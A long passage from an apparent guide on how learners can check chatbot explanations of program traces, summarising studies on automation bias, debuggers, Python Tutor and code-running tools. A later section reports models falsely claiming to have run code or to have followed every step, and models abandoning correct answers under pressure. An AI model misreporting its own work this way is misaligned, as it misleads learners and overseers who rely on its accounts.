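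Zi and colleagues suggest that the cause was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The study could not test this hypothesis because it had no comparison group that believed a person had written the code. A student who can't read `word[::-1]` may instead enter the intended output because it is the best available guess. The count may also include students who misunderstood the description and repeated the same wrong answer for a correct function. Each student predicted 15 outputs and had to make the error only once to be counted.

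An older study suggests that students overlook faults even when no AI is involved. In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023) asked 964 students in a first-year C programming course to list any errors in three short functions. The researchers told them that the code might be faulty or correct, and did not present it as the work of an AI. The students identified the planted fault in only 34.5% of the faulty functions, but treated 92.8% of the fault-free ones as correct.

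That contrast overstates the students' bias towards accepting code, because the researchers counted a blank answer as "no errors". Without the blanks, the figure for fault-free code falls to about 77%. Still, most students missed the planted faults, so beginners can miss errors even without any special trust in machines. On the same task, GPT-3 found 87.3% of the faults and GPT-4 found 99.2%, though both also reported many problems in correct code. So in 2023, models were already better than first-year students at finding such faults.

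In the study by Zi and colleagues, 16 of the 32 students described cases where they thought the code was wrong but could not predict what it would return. Six of them could not connect the bug to what the code was supposed to do. Such a learner might doubt a chatbot's explanation but be unable to say which step is false.

### Judging a statement about code

Zi and colleagues tested how well students read code, not how well they judge a chatbot's explanation of it. That is a different task because the explanation gives students an answer to accept or reject.

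The closest controlled test involved more experienced people. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false) written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They then judged whether each assertion described its function correctly.

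The beginners accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have rejected by guessing at random. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it returns `[1]`. The incorrect assertion looked plausible, but it required the result `[1, 1]` for these inputs. Only 10% of participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

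Some assertions came with a plain-language comment describing them, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve participants' judgement. Comments that left out part of the assertion may have lowered accuracy, which was 54% with them and 63% with no comment, although that difference could be due to chance. Confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25, a statistically significant increase. Participants also spent less time on incorrect assertions they accepted (97 seconds on average) than on those they caught (123 seconds).

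An assertion is a claim about every possible input, whereas a trace describes a single run, so a wrong trace may be easier to catch. On the other hand, these participants knew their task was to look for mistakes, and most had years of experience. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that more experienced participants judged the assertions better, but none were complete beginners.

Missing steps may be especially hard to notice. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of an AI's data analyses. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best participants earned a bonus. Even so, all ten missed some serious flaws, and they noticed wrong statements more often than omissions. The explanations described the code accurately, and the flaws lay in the choice of analysis,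 so the study does not measure how well people check traces. But a similar weakness would matter for traces, because Abdollahi and colleagues attributed 8% of failed traces to skipped statements.

Studies that plant errors in a code trace and count how many beginners notice them are hard to find. In *Beyond verbal self-explanations*, Gandhi and Muldner (2026) studied the notes students made on a ChatGPT solution to a tracing problem. A bibliography by Third Bit (2026) lists a 2024 study by Akcapinar on the broader question of whether programming students accept incorrect information from an AI assistant. The share of wrong traces that beginners catch is therefore unknown, and the best estimates come from other subjects and other kinds of explanation.

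### A chatbot with planted errors

The most relevant study of beginners comes from statistics teaching. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for an introductory statistics lesson and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main figures. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could freely use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

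On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. They may have noticed more errors than they reported. But the bonus gave them a reason to report errors, and most learners who ask a chatbot about their homework have no such reason to look for them.

Participants who encountered the chatbot's errors averaged 25% to 30% correct on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. These scores come from practice during the lesson, so they do not measure how much worse the participants would do on a later test, but Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and participants' belief in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though the researchers used statistical methods to estimate the effect of the errors themselves.

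Interviews and surveys helped explain why participants missed so many errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which fails when they know little or have learned something wrong. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially on new topics. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors.

Some groups were more affected than others:

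- People with less experience of chatbots, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors.
- Errors lowered practice scores more for people who knew less about statistics beforehand, and more for women than for men.

Zi and colleagues found that students who had not grown up speaking English did worse at understanding the descriptions, but found no such difference for the code. They also did not find that students who used AI more often understood the code better or worse. With only 32 students, they could easily have missed a real difference.

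The 15% figure comes from a statistics lesson and may not apply fully to code. In both cases, learners ask about something they don't understand and receive a fluent answer. However, the planted errors in the lesson were false statements about statistics, while many errors in traces are slips in counting or arithmetic, which a careful reader can catch without knowing much about programming. Unlike the statistics participants, a learner can also run the program and get the correct output in seconds. But those participants had a textbook and the internet and still missed most errors, so learners who can check an answer won't necessarily do so.

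Errors are also rarer in practice than in an experiment that plants them. If a chatbot gives the wrong output for 2 of 100 short programs, and a learner has a 15% chance of catching each error, the learner has about a 72% chance of missing both. A learner who believes even two errors may carry a misunderstanding into the next exercise. Li, Song and colleagues have since examined chatbot designs intended to address these problems in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

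### When learners have evidence that the chatbot is wrong

A learner can misjudge a chatbot even when a test has already shown what the code does. In late 2023, Rahe and Maalej (2025, *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*) gave 37 beginners at the University of Hamburg a Java exercise and optional access to GPT-3.5. In one part, the students had to find a fault in some code and write a method that triggered it. The researchers chose an exercise that the model could not reliably solve, and only about 9% of its solutions to this part were correct.

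One student asked a chatbot for help several times and received wrong solutions. The chatbot then wrongly stated that the code had no fault, which would mean that the exercise had no solution. The student trusted this claim more than the exercise sheet, concluded that the researchers had set an impossible task as a trick, and quit.

Rahe and Maalej call this an isolated incident, and the model is now old. But other students also received replies that contradicted the automatic tests. For example, after the tests had rejected a solution, the chatbot assured one student that it would work.

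Another student made the opposite mistake and dismissed a correct answer. The chatbot had given a working solution with a correct explanation, but the code included the keyword `static`, which the course had not covered and the tests did not allow. The chatbot removed the keyword, but the student copied only part of the corrected code, which left the keyword in. The tests failed again, and the student repeatedly told the chatbot that its fix had not worked. The student submitted a passing solution nine minutes after the chatbot's first correct one. A more accurate chatbot would not have prevented this, because the student could not tell whether the error was in the chatbot's code or in the copying.

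Younger learners face a similar problem. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) observed 23 children aged 9 to 13 who were learning Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks. The children could talk to a voice tutor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had access to their programs through screen sharing. Most worked on making a cartoon cat walk in a square or a starfish move with the arrow keys, so they could see when the program went wrong.

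The tutor missed an existing error in 61.5% of the 603 turns that concerned errors. In one case, a child said the program had not worked at all, and the tutor replied that they had now programmed the square. Some misses were less serious, because the tutor said something true about another part of the program. The model dates from 2025 and worked from live speech and images, so the rate is weak evidence of how well a current chatbot reads pasted code.

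Corrections made up only 4.4% of what the children said to the tutor, and that figure includes complaints about its tone or speed. A video had warned them that the tutor could be wrong, but nine of the 23 still said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct. The researchers rated 98% of the tutor's turns as natural-sounding, so the way it spoke gave the children little reason to doubt it.

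Finishing an exercise does not show that a learner has understood the code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that students changing existing programs performed much better with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but understood the code no better. How clear an explanation feels is also a poor guide to understanding. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers rated AI-rewritten error messages as more readable than Python's own, but the paper warns that such messages may still not help people repair their code.

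### Do wrong explanations always harm learning?

Two studies of mathematics teaching found that people can learn from explanations that contain errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work on twelve problems. Three groups received AI-written feedback, with errors in none of it, half of it or all of it, and the fourth group received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

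The learners whose feedback always contained errors and those with accurate feedback both improved significantly, and both improved more than those who received no feedback. Those who saw only faulty feedback also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the mathematics. Exercises that deliberately give students faulty AI code, like those in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), rely on a similar idea.

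The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a significant gain. This might be chance, but it could also be because learners soon notice feedback that is always wrong and find it harder to dismiss feedback that is sometimes right. A chatbot that explains short programs is right nearly all the time, so its rare errors may be even harder to notice, and learners would then miss the benefit of working out what went wrong. Learners who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, which again puts beginners at a disadvantage.

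In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues also found some benefit from flawed explanations. People who saw incorrect AI explanations, with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, learned less than people who saw correct explanations but more than people who saw only the correct answer.

By contrast, misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate in a trial of 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

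The type of error may explain some of the difference. A mathematics explanation with a wrong sum can still teach the right method, whereas a misleading medical explanation supports the wrong conclusion. Program traces can contain either type of error. If a chatbot adds 2, 3, 1 and 2 and gets 9, the learner still sees how a loop builds up a total, and the harm may be limited to one wrong output. Nearly half of the failed traces that Abdollahi and colleagues labelled were computation errors, and many of those may be fairly harmless.

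The constructed explanation of `count_groups` would probably do more damage. A learner who believed it would think that the loop counts the first group before any letter has changed, which is false. If they were trying to find out why the function failed a test that expected 3, they would think the function already returns 3 and might look for the fault in the test.

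## How can a reader check a trace?

The surest way to check a predicted trace is to run the program and compare. There are three steps, from the quickest to the most thorough:

1. Run the program on the exact input used in the explanation and compare the output.
2. Record the values along the way, either by adding a line that prints them or by using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at each line and shows its variables.
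3. Compare the recorded values with the explanation from the top, and stop at the first wrong step.

A wrong output is enough to reject an explanation, but a correct output isn't enough to accept one.

### Checking two explanations of `count_groups`

The line `print(count_groups("aabbbc"))` displays 2. This rules out the first constructed explanation, which ended at 3, but not the second, which also ended at 2 because its two mistakes cancelled out.

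One extra line inside the loop exposes both:

```
def count_groups(s):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] != s[i-1]:
            count = count + 1
        print(i, s[i-1], s[i], count)
    return count
```

The new line is indented to the same level as `if`, so it runs on every pass. If it were indented one level further, it would be inside the `if` and print only at `i = 2` and `i = 5`, and the reader would miss the pass where both explanations first go wrong.

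The first four columns below show what the program prints. The last two show the value of `count` in each explanation.

| `i` | `s[i-1]` | `s[i]` | Real `count` | Explanation ending at 3 | Explanation ending at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | b | b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | b | b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | b | c | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first wrong step is at `i = 1` in both, and the printed characters show why: both are "a".

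After the first wrong step, it helps to compare how much each value changes instead of the values themselves. In the explanation ending at 3, every later change is right. The explanation ending at 2 has a second mistake at `i = 5`, where `count` should rise by 1 but doesn't. Comparing only the values would miss this mistake, because they match the correct ones again in that row.

Printing every pass of a long loop produces too much text. In `count_groups`, the line `if i == 500: print(i, count)` would print only the pass where `i` is 500. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* uses similar checkpoints, and it also confirmed that the extra lines left each program's normal output unchanged. The same check is useful here because a careless print line can alter a program, for example by calling `pop`, which removes an item from a list.

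### What the output alone can't correct

A learner who sees that an explanation is wrong still has to work out why. *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution* (Hassan and Zilles, 2022) examines how well students do this with their own mistakes, using interviews with 31 students who had completed an introductory Python course. The students predicted the outputs of short programs. To check their predictions, some could run the code and see only its output, while others had a line-by-line debugger. The researchers analysed the ten interviews that contained relevant errors, five with each tool.

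| Student's mistake | Output only | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Right order of lines, but a wrong value that changed the answer | Students corrected it | Students corrected it |
| Wrong order of lines that changed the answer | Nobody corrected it | Some students corrected it |
| Mistake that left the answer unchanged | Nobody corrected it | Nobody corrected it |

One student thought that Python's `insert` replaces an item in a list, and predicted `[3, 3, 7, 7, 8]`. The real output was `[3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 13]`. The student saw that 13 was still there and realised that `insert` adds an item without removing one.

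Mistakes about control flow were harder to correct. Many students didn't know that `return` ends a function, so they expected one program to return both "Y" and "I". When they saw only "Y", they invented a false rule about `elif`, a keyword that introduces an alternative condition. Some students with a debugger understood as soon as they saw the program stop at `return`, but others saw this and still blamed a different line.

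No tool helped when a mistake had no effect on the answer. One student believed that `a and p >= 79` compares both `a` and `p` with 79. The condition was false under either reading, so the student got the right answer and kept the misunderstanding.

A learner checking a chatbot could make the same mistake. Suppose they believe the explanation of `count_groups` that ends at 3, then run the code and see 2. They might conclude that the loop stops before the last letter, which would also give 2 because `count` in the false explanation is 2 after `i = 4`. The printed values rule this out, since they include a pass with `i = 5`. Running "aabb" would also rule it out, because the false account predicts 2 but the function returns 1.

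The study is small, and the two groups came from different rounds of interviews, so it can't show how common these problems are. The students were also checking their own reasoning, not a chatbot's. But the third row of the table follows almost directly from what a learner can see, because a correct answer gives them no reason to look for a mistake.

### Stepping through a recorded trace

Python Tutor produces a recorded trace without any added print lines. The learner pastes in the program and a call such as `count_groups("aabbbc")`, then moves forwards and backwards through the run. The site is free, needs no account and also handles Java, C, C++ and JavaScript. It runs the learner's code on real versions of these languages, so the values it displays are not predictions. (Its optional AI tutor is a separate feature.)

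The site's creator describes how it works in *Online Python Tutor* (Guo, 2013). Python's standard debugger module stops the program at every line, and the site saves the following:

- the number of the line about to run, and whether the step is an ordinary line, a function call, a return or an error
- the values of all variables, including those of every function still in progress
- the lists and other objects in memory
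- everything the program has printed so far

The trace saves the values from just before the marked line runs. When the arrow for the next line points to `count = count + 1`, the display still shows the old `count`, and the new one appears at the next step. A learner who overlooks this could think a correct explanation is wrong.

The recording stops after 1,000 steps for Python, Java and JavaScript, and after about 300 for C and C++. `count_groups` uses two or three steps per character, so a string longer than a few hundred characters won't fit. Programs can't open files or use the internet, and Python programs can use only some of the standard modules.

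Python Tutor also treats each line as a single step, so it doesn't show how Python evaluates the parts of a condition. Hassan and Zilles point out that this hides misunderstandings like the one about `and`. Printing the parts separately, with `print(a, p >= 79)`, would show their values.

Students don't always do better with a debugger. In *Evaluating How Novices Utilize Debuggers and Code Execution to Understand Code* (Hassan, Zeng and Zilles, 2024), 421 students in an introductory course had to describe the overall purpose of a short function. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of eight functions and one of two tools.

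| Tool | Correct descriptions | Average number of inputs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code and seeing the output | 44.9% | 3.63 |
| Python Tutor | 30.1% | 2.55 |

Students may have done better with output alone because they tried more inputs. Python Tutor became relatively more useful as the functions became more complex. In the researchers' statistical model, Python Tutor and output alone were equally useful at a cyclomatic complexity of about 5, though this is a rough figure from only eight functions. `count_groups` scores 3, so a learner who wants to know its purpose could sensibly start by trying several inputs. To check the steps of an explanation, however, the learner needs the intermediate values.

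Python Tutor also helps only if learners read the steps. In interviews with 18 other students, some jumped straight to the end of the run and misunderstood the function. One student avoided the tool because the run had 27 steps, and answered wrongly. The student then solved the problem after the interviewer suggested stepping through the run.

### Choosing inputs that can expose an error

An input can expose a wrong explanation only if the explanation predicts something different from what the program does. Here are three possible descriptions of `count_groups` and what each predicts:

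| Input | Number of groups | Changes between neighbours | Different letters, minus one | Function returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "" (empty) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "a" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "aaaa" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "aabbbc" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "aba" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A learner can check whether the function counts groups or changes by running it on "a", which has one group and no changes. The function returns 0, so it isn't counting groups. The empty string doesn't distinguish the two, because it has no groups and no changes.

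The last description is wrong but harder to reject. It matches the function on "a", "aaaa" and "aabbbc", so a learner who tried only those inputs would probably accept it. It fails on "aba", where a letter comes back after a different one.

One interviewed student made this kind of mistake with a function that checks whether every number in a list is prime. The student got "false" for one input and "true" after changing a number to 7, and concluded that the function checks for odd numbers. The input `[9]` would have exposed the error, because 9 is odd but not prime.

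Four kinds of input are worth trying on most short programs:

- **Inputs that skip the loop.** Both "" and "a" do this in `count_groups`.
- **Inputs that take each branch.** "aa" makes the condition false on the only pass, and "ab" makes it true.
- **Repeated values.** "aba" repeats a letter after a gap, and "aaaa" repeats it without one.
- **Boundaries.** In "abb" the only change is at the first pair of letters, and in "aab" it is at the last pair. These inputs can expose a loop that starts late or stops early.

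For programs that use numbers, the boundaries include zero and the smallest and largest values allowed. Abdollahi and colleagues used such values to build many of their edge inputs, on which the models did worse. These inputs are therefore useful for testing both the program and the chatbot's explanation.

Students can combine the two tools. One interviewed student first ran several inputs to find some that gave different outputs, then stepped through only those in Python Tutor. This saves time, but it can miss errors, because two inputs can give the same output through different steps. For example, "a" and "aaaa" both return 0, but the loop runs only for "aaaa".

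Testing more inputs can't prove that a general description is right, even if they all match. For `count_groups`, the proof comes from the code: `count` starts at 0, the loop compares every neighbouring pair once, and the only line that changes `count` adds 1 when the two characters differ.

### When the code can't run

A learner can check that the explanation copies the input and the final answer correctly even when they have only part of the program, lack a file it needs or are working on paper.

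A reader can also quickly check a trace by counting the passes of a loop. `range(a, b)` gives `b - a` values if `b` is larger than `a`, and none otherwise. For "aabbbc", `range(1, 6)` gives five values, so an explanation with six passes must be wrong. Each pass adds at most 1, so the result must be between 0 and 5.

A reader can catch other errors by checking types and lengths. In Python 3, `4 / 2` gives the decimal number 2.0, while `4 // 2` gives the whole number 2. Inserting an item into a list of five must produce a list of six, so checking the length alone would have exposed the student's mistake about `insert`.

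The explanation of `count_groups` that ends at 3 satisfies all these checks, since it has five passes and its result is a whole number between 0 and 5. To find its mistake without running the code, a learner has to trace the program by hand.

In *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018) spent about five minutes teaching 13 beginners a simple method for tracing a program. The students found the line where the program starts and worked through the code from there, one line at a time. They kept a table of variables, crossing out each old value as they wrote the new one, and started a new table for every function call. On six problems, they averaged 30.0 points out of 36, compared with 24.6 for 11 students who used their own methods.

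The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had helped the first group apply the method to the first problem. But there is good reason to expect a written table to help, because *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) found that people can remember the values of about seven variables and sometimes mix up which value belongs to which variable.

It makes sense to write the table before reading the chatbot's explanation, so that the explanation can't influence what the learner writes. If the two disagree about a short program, the chatbot is more likely than the learner to be right, but the learner has a specific row to examine. At `i = 1`, for example, the learner only needs to check whether the first two letters of "aabbbc" differ.

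### Asking again or asking another chatbot

A learner can also ask the same question in a new chat or ask a different chatbot. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, unless the program depends on randomness or the system clock.

Agreement between two chatbots is harder to interpret because they may get the same programs wrong. Suppose each gets 2% of short programs wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1 program in 2,500. If half of the programs each got wrong were the same ones, both would be wrong on 1 in 100, and asking the second chatbot would remove only half of the risk.

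Models share mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

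A model can also repeat its own mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The error rate would be far lower on short programs, which are much easier for current models. The study also didn't include models with a reasoning mode. Even so, a consistent answer about a program can probably still be wrong.

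Agreement may be stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. In Ding's results, it was a better sign of correctness on mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on questions with four options. Two chatbots are unlikely to both reach 251,502 through unrelated mistakes. But for `count_groups("aabbbc")`, the function's name could lead both to answer 3.

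There is little direct evidence on code traces. In the small pilot for the October 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol tried each of 12 difficult programs in three new sessions and failed on at least one of them all three times. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) asked a model five times whether pieces of C code would compile, or turn into a working program. Repeating the question made a correct answer more likely to appear, but did not provide a way to identify it.

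Asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) presents a test that counts this as a failure. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that, in small open models, the length of the reply determines whether the model gives in to such pressure or corrects itself. This is a reason to ask for a complete new trace instead of a yes or no.

Models can correct some mistakes once something draws attention to them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model tested could recover from some errors that researchers had planted in its reasoning. Noticing their own errors seems to be harder. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), four models reported average confidence of 95% or more as they made their first mistake. They were 4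 to 23 percentage points more likely to recover when a note inserted at the mistaken step expressed low confidence rather than high confidence. Inserting low-confidence notes at correct steps lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 23 points.

Theron inserted the notes into the models' own reasoning, so a user's message might not have the same effect. But the result suggests that a learner should point to a specific step where possible. "The program prints `count` as 0 at `i = 1`, but you wrote 1" gives the chatbot a fact to work from, whereas "Are you sure?" challenges right and wrong steps equally.

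### When a real run is misleading or unsafe

If a program uses random numbers or the current time, the chatbot's values can differ from the learner's even when both are correct. A learner can make a Python program repeat its random choices by adding `random.seed(1)` at the start, and can replace the current time with a fixed value. The chatbot then needs to explain this same version.

Results also depend on the language version. `3 / 2` gives 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3. Python Tutor currently uses Python 3.11, so a program written for a newer version may fail there even if the chatbot's explanation is right.

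Some code isn't safe to run on a learner's own computer, such as a program from an unknown source that deletes files or sends data over the internet. Python Tutor blocks access to files and networks, so it's safer for running short examples. But a program that needs a file or a website won't run there, and the learner will have to trace it by hand or replace the missing data with a small made-up example.

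## Does letting the chatbot run the code solve the problem?

Running the code gives the right output if the chatbot runs the learner's own program on the learner's own input. It doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will explain the steps correctly, because a run returns only what the program prints, and the model still writes the explanation. A chatbot can also claim to have run code when it hasn't.

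### What happens during a tool call

Suppose a learner asks Claude to run `count_groups("aabbbc")`. Based on Anthropic's documentation for developers, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Claude judges whether running code would help.
2. It writes a request. For example, it might save the function to a file with `print(count_groups("aabbbc"))` as the last line, then write the command that runs the file.
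3. Anthropic's servers run the command in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with its own copy of Python.
4. The printed output, 2, comes back as text and becomes part of the conversation.
5. Claude reads this text and either writes another request or replies to the learner.

Only the third and fourth steps involve the real program. The model generates everything else.

| Part of the exchange | Where it comes from | Can it be wrong? |
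|---|---|---|
| Code and input in the request | The model | Yes, they may differ from what the learner pasted |
| Printed output and error messages | The real run | Not for the code and input in the request |
| Output stated in the reply | The model, copying the result | Yes, but copying a short result is easy |
| Explanation of the steps | The model | Yes |

The two sources even reach the user's software differently. When a developer has Anthropic's system send a reply as the model writes it, the model's request to run a command arrives in fragments, and the result arrives in one piece after a pause while the command runs.

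The constructed explanation, in which two mistakes cancel out, also matches the printed 2. Knowing the real output might encourage this kind of error, since a model could distort its explanation to reach the correct answer, as GPT-4 sometimes did to fit a wrong one. How often this happens after a real run is unknown.

### Supplying one correct value

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a narrower use of tools, in which the model received the result of a single calculation. They randomly sampled 439 of the 670 failed traces that they had attributed to computation errors. For each one, they found the calculation that the model had got wrong, then wrote and ran a line of Python that did it correctly. For the sum that Gemini calculated as 9, such a line could be `2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2)`, which gives 8.0. They then gave the model the correct part of its trace and the verified result, and asked it to update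 its reasoning and answer again.

| Model | Wrong before | Still wrong afterwards | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 36 | 56% |
| o4-mini | 71 | 32 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 131 | 56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 155 | 57 | 63% |
| Total | 439 | 181 | 59% |

These figures do not show how well an automatic system would perform, because the researchers already knew that each trace was wrong, located the error themselves and wrote the calculation by hand. A chatbot working alone would have to recognise which calculation it was likely to get wrong and write correct code for it.

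The experiment also had no comparison group in which the models tried again without the correct value. They might have corrected some errors on a second attempt anyway, so the supplied value may not account for the full 59%.

The 181 traces that stayed wrong are more informative. Abdollahi and colleagues give several reasons for them, though not how common each one was:

- The model did not work the supplied value into its reasoning properly.
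- The trace had other problems, such as a wrong loop or branch, or an earlier mistake that carried forward.
- The model made a new mistake while revising its answer.
- The model lost track of the context or did not connect the value to the right part of the program.

A chatbot that runs the whole program avoids these problems for the output, because it only has to copy the result. It could still have them when it explains the steps, because it writes the explanation itself and has to fit a real value into it.

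### When the chatbot writes the program it runs

A real run is only as useful as the code in the request. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which the model is given no program, only the description of a programming exercise and an input, and must predict the correct output.

A model can write a program and run it, but a small bug can make the output wrong. It can instead write pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and work through the steps without running anything. This avoids bugs in the final code, but the model can make mistakes while simulating the steps.

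DUET combines running code with simulating pseudocode. It collects ten outputs from each method and chooses the final answer by vote. If all the valid outputs from one method agree, their votes count for more. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on 442 LiveCodeBench problems and chose every method's answers by vote.

| Method | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Predict the output directly | 74.2% |
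| Write code and run it | 75.5% |
| Write code and simulate it | 72.2% |
| Write pseudocode and simulate it | 74.1% |
| DUET | 81.1% |

DUET voted over twenty outputs, while each single method had ten. But a combination of two kinds of simulation scored only 73.6%, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain.

On a smaller set of 76 problems, the researchers separated the cases where the model's code was correct from those where it failed at least one test.

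| Model's code | Run the code | Simulate pseudocode | DUET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86.7% | 97.3% |
| Wrong | 39.4% | 53.9% | 51.1% |

Simulating pseudocode often beat running the generated code on runs of up to about 100 steps, but did worse on longer runs.

The top row describes the situation of a learner who pastes in a program. The learner wants to know what this program does, so running it gives the right output even if it has a bug. Adding simulated answers to the vote can only reduce accuracy here, and it lowered DUET's score from 100% to 97.3%.

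The bottom row applies if the chatbot changes the program before running it. For example, a chatbot might "tidy" `count_groups` by setting `count` to 1 at the start, because the name suggests that it should count groups. The tool would then return 3 for "aabbbc", which is a real output, but of a different program. Programs that ask for typed input carry a similar risk. Nobody is typing in the container, so the model has to supply the input itself or rewrite the line that asks for it.

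Running a program also can't show whether it does what an exercise requires. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20 programs for each exercise and used predicted outputs as tests to choose between them. The top choice was correct 54.2% of the time when the model predicted those outputs directly, but 48.6% when it got them by running generated code. Han and colleagues suspect this is because a faulty program passes tests built from its own faulty output. Similarly, a learner who asks whether `count_groups` is correct needs to compare its output with the exercise sheet.

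### False claims of having run code

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI gave the released version a Python tool, so most ChatGPT users no longer face this situation. But a model with a tool can still answer without using it.

Halstead and Westover describe a related false claim in an undated post about o3-mini, an older reasoning model. They gave it a program that finds a number's prime factors by trying divisors in order, starting from 2. They told it to carry out every step exactly as written, then say whether it had skipped any. The input was 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, so the program has to try 1,860 divisors to find the first factor. The model consistently found no factors, yet often said it had skipped nothing.

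The code also contained a comment that wrongly implied the number was prime. Without this comment, o3-mini still almost always called the number prime, but it was much less likely to claim that it had tried every divisor.

Halstead and Westover suggest that the model's training may have encouraged such claims. During one stage, another model scored its replies without seeing its reasoning, so a false statement about the method could earn as much reward as a true one. They consider other explanations, such as confusion about which instructions take priority. The post is informal, and they chose its most striking example because the model's reasoning summary seemed to admit the deception.

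In another prompt, they told the model to run some code instead of simulating it, and then to certify that it had. They list this among the prompts that seem to make reasoning models lie about their work. A chatbot's assurance that it ran the code is therefore weak evidence that it did. There seems to be no published figure for how often the newest chatbots make such false claims when they explain a learner's program.

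### How to recognise a real run

A model can write a code block, the word "Output" and the number 2 as ordinary text without running any code. To confirm that the code ran, the learner needs to find the record of the run, which the chatbot's software keeps separately from the reply.

In ChatGPT, this record is in the Activity panel. According to Willison (2026), *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, clicking "Thinking" or a label such as "Thought for 32s" opens the panel. He writes that ChatGPT might falsely claim in the main window to have run something, but it can't fake the logs in the panel.

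His example also shows how much a reply can leave out. He asked ChatGPT to install and demonstrate a small software package. ChatGPT replied that it had installed the package and run a script. The panel showed that it had also found files missing after the first installation and installed the package again.

According to the online course provider Coursera, when ChatGPT analyses data, its reply ends with a "View analysis" button that shows the code it wrote and ran. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, Claude summarises its actions for the user, who can also review what it did in its computing environment. Summaries are less useful than the commands and their raw output.

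Once learners have found the record, they should check four things:

- **Whether it includes a run.** Claude can also use its tool to create or read a file. A record that it created `count_groups.py` does not show that it ran the program.
- **Whether the code and input are the learner's own.** Even a small correction can change the output.
- **Whether the run succeeded.** The tool may be unavailable or reach its time limit. Any output that the chatbot then gives is a prediction.
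- **Whether the recorded output matches the reply.** If they differ, the recorded output is the one to trust.

If there is no record of a run, it is safest to treat the answer as a prediction.

### Which chatbots can run a learner's program?

ChatGPT and Claude can both run code on their free plans, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its chatbot will run every program a user pastes in.

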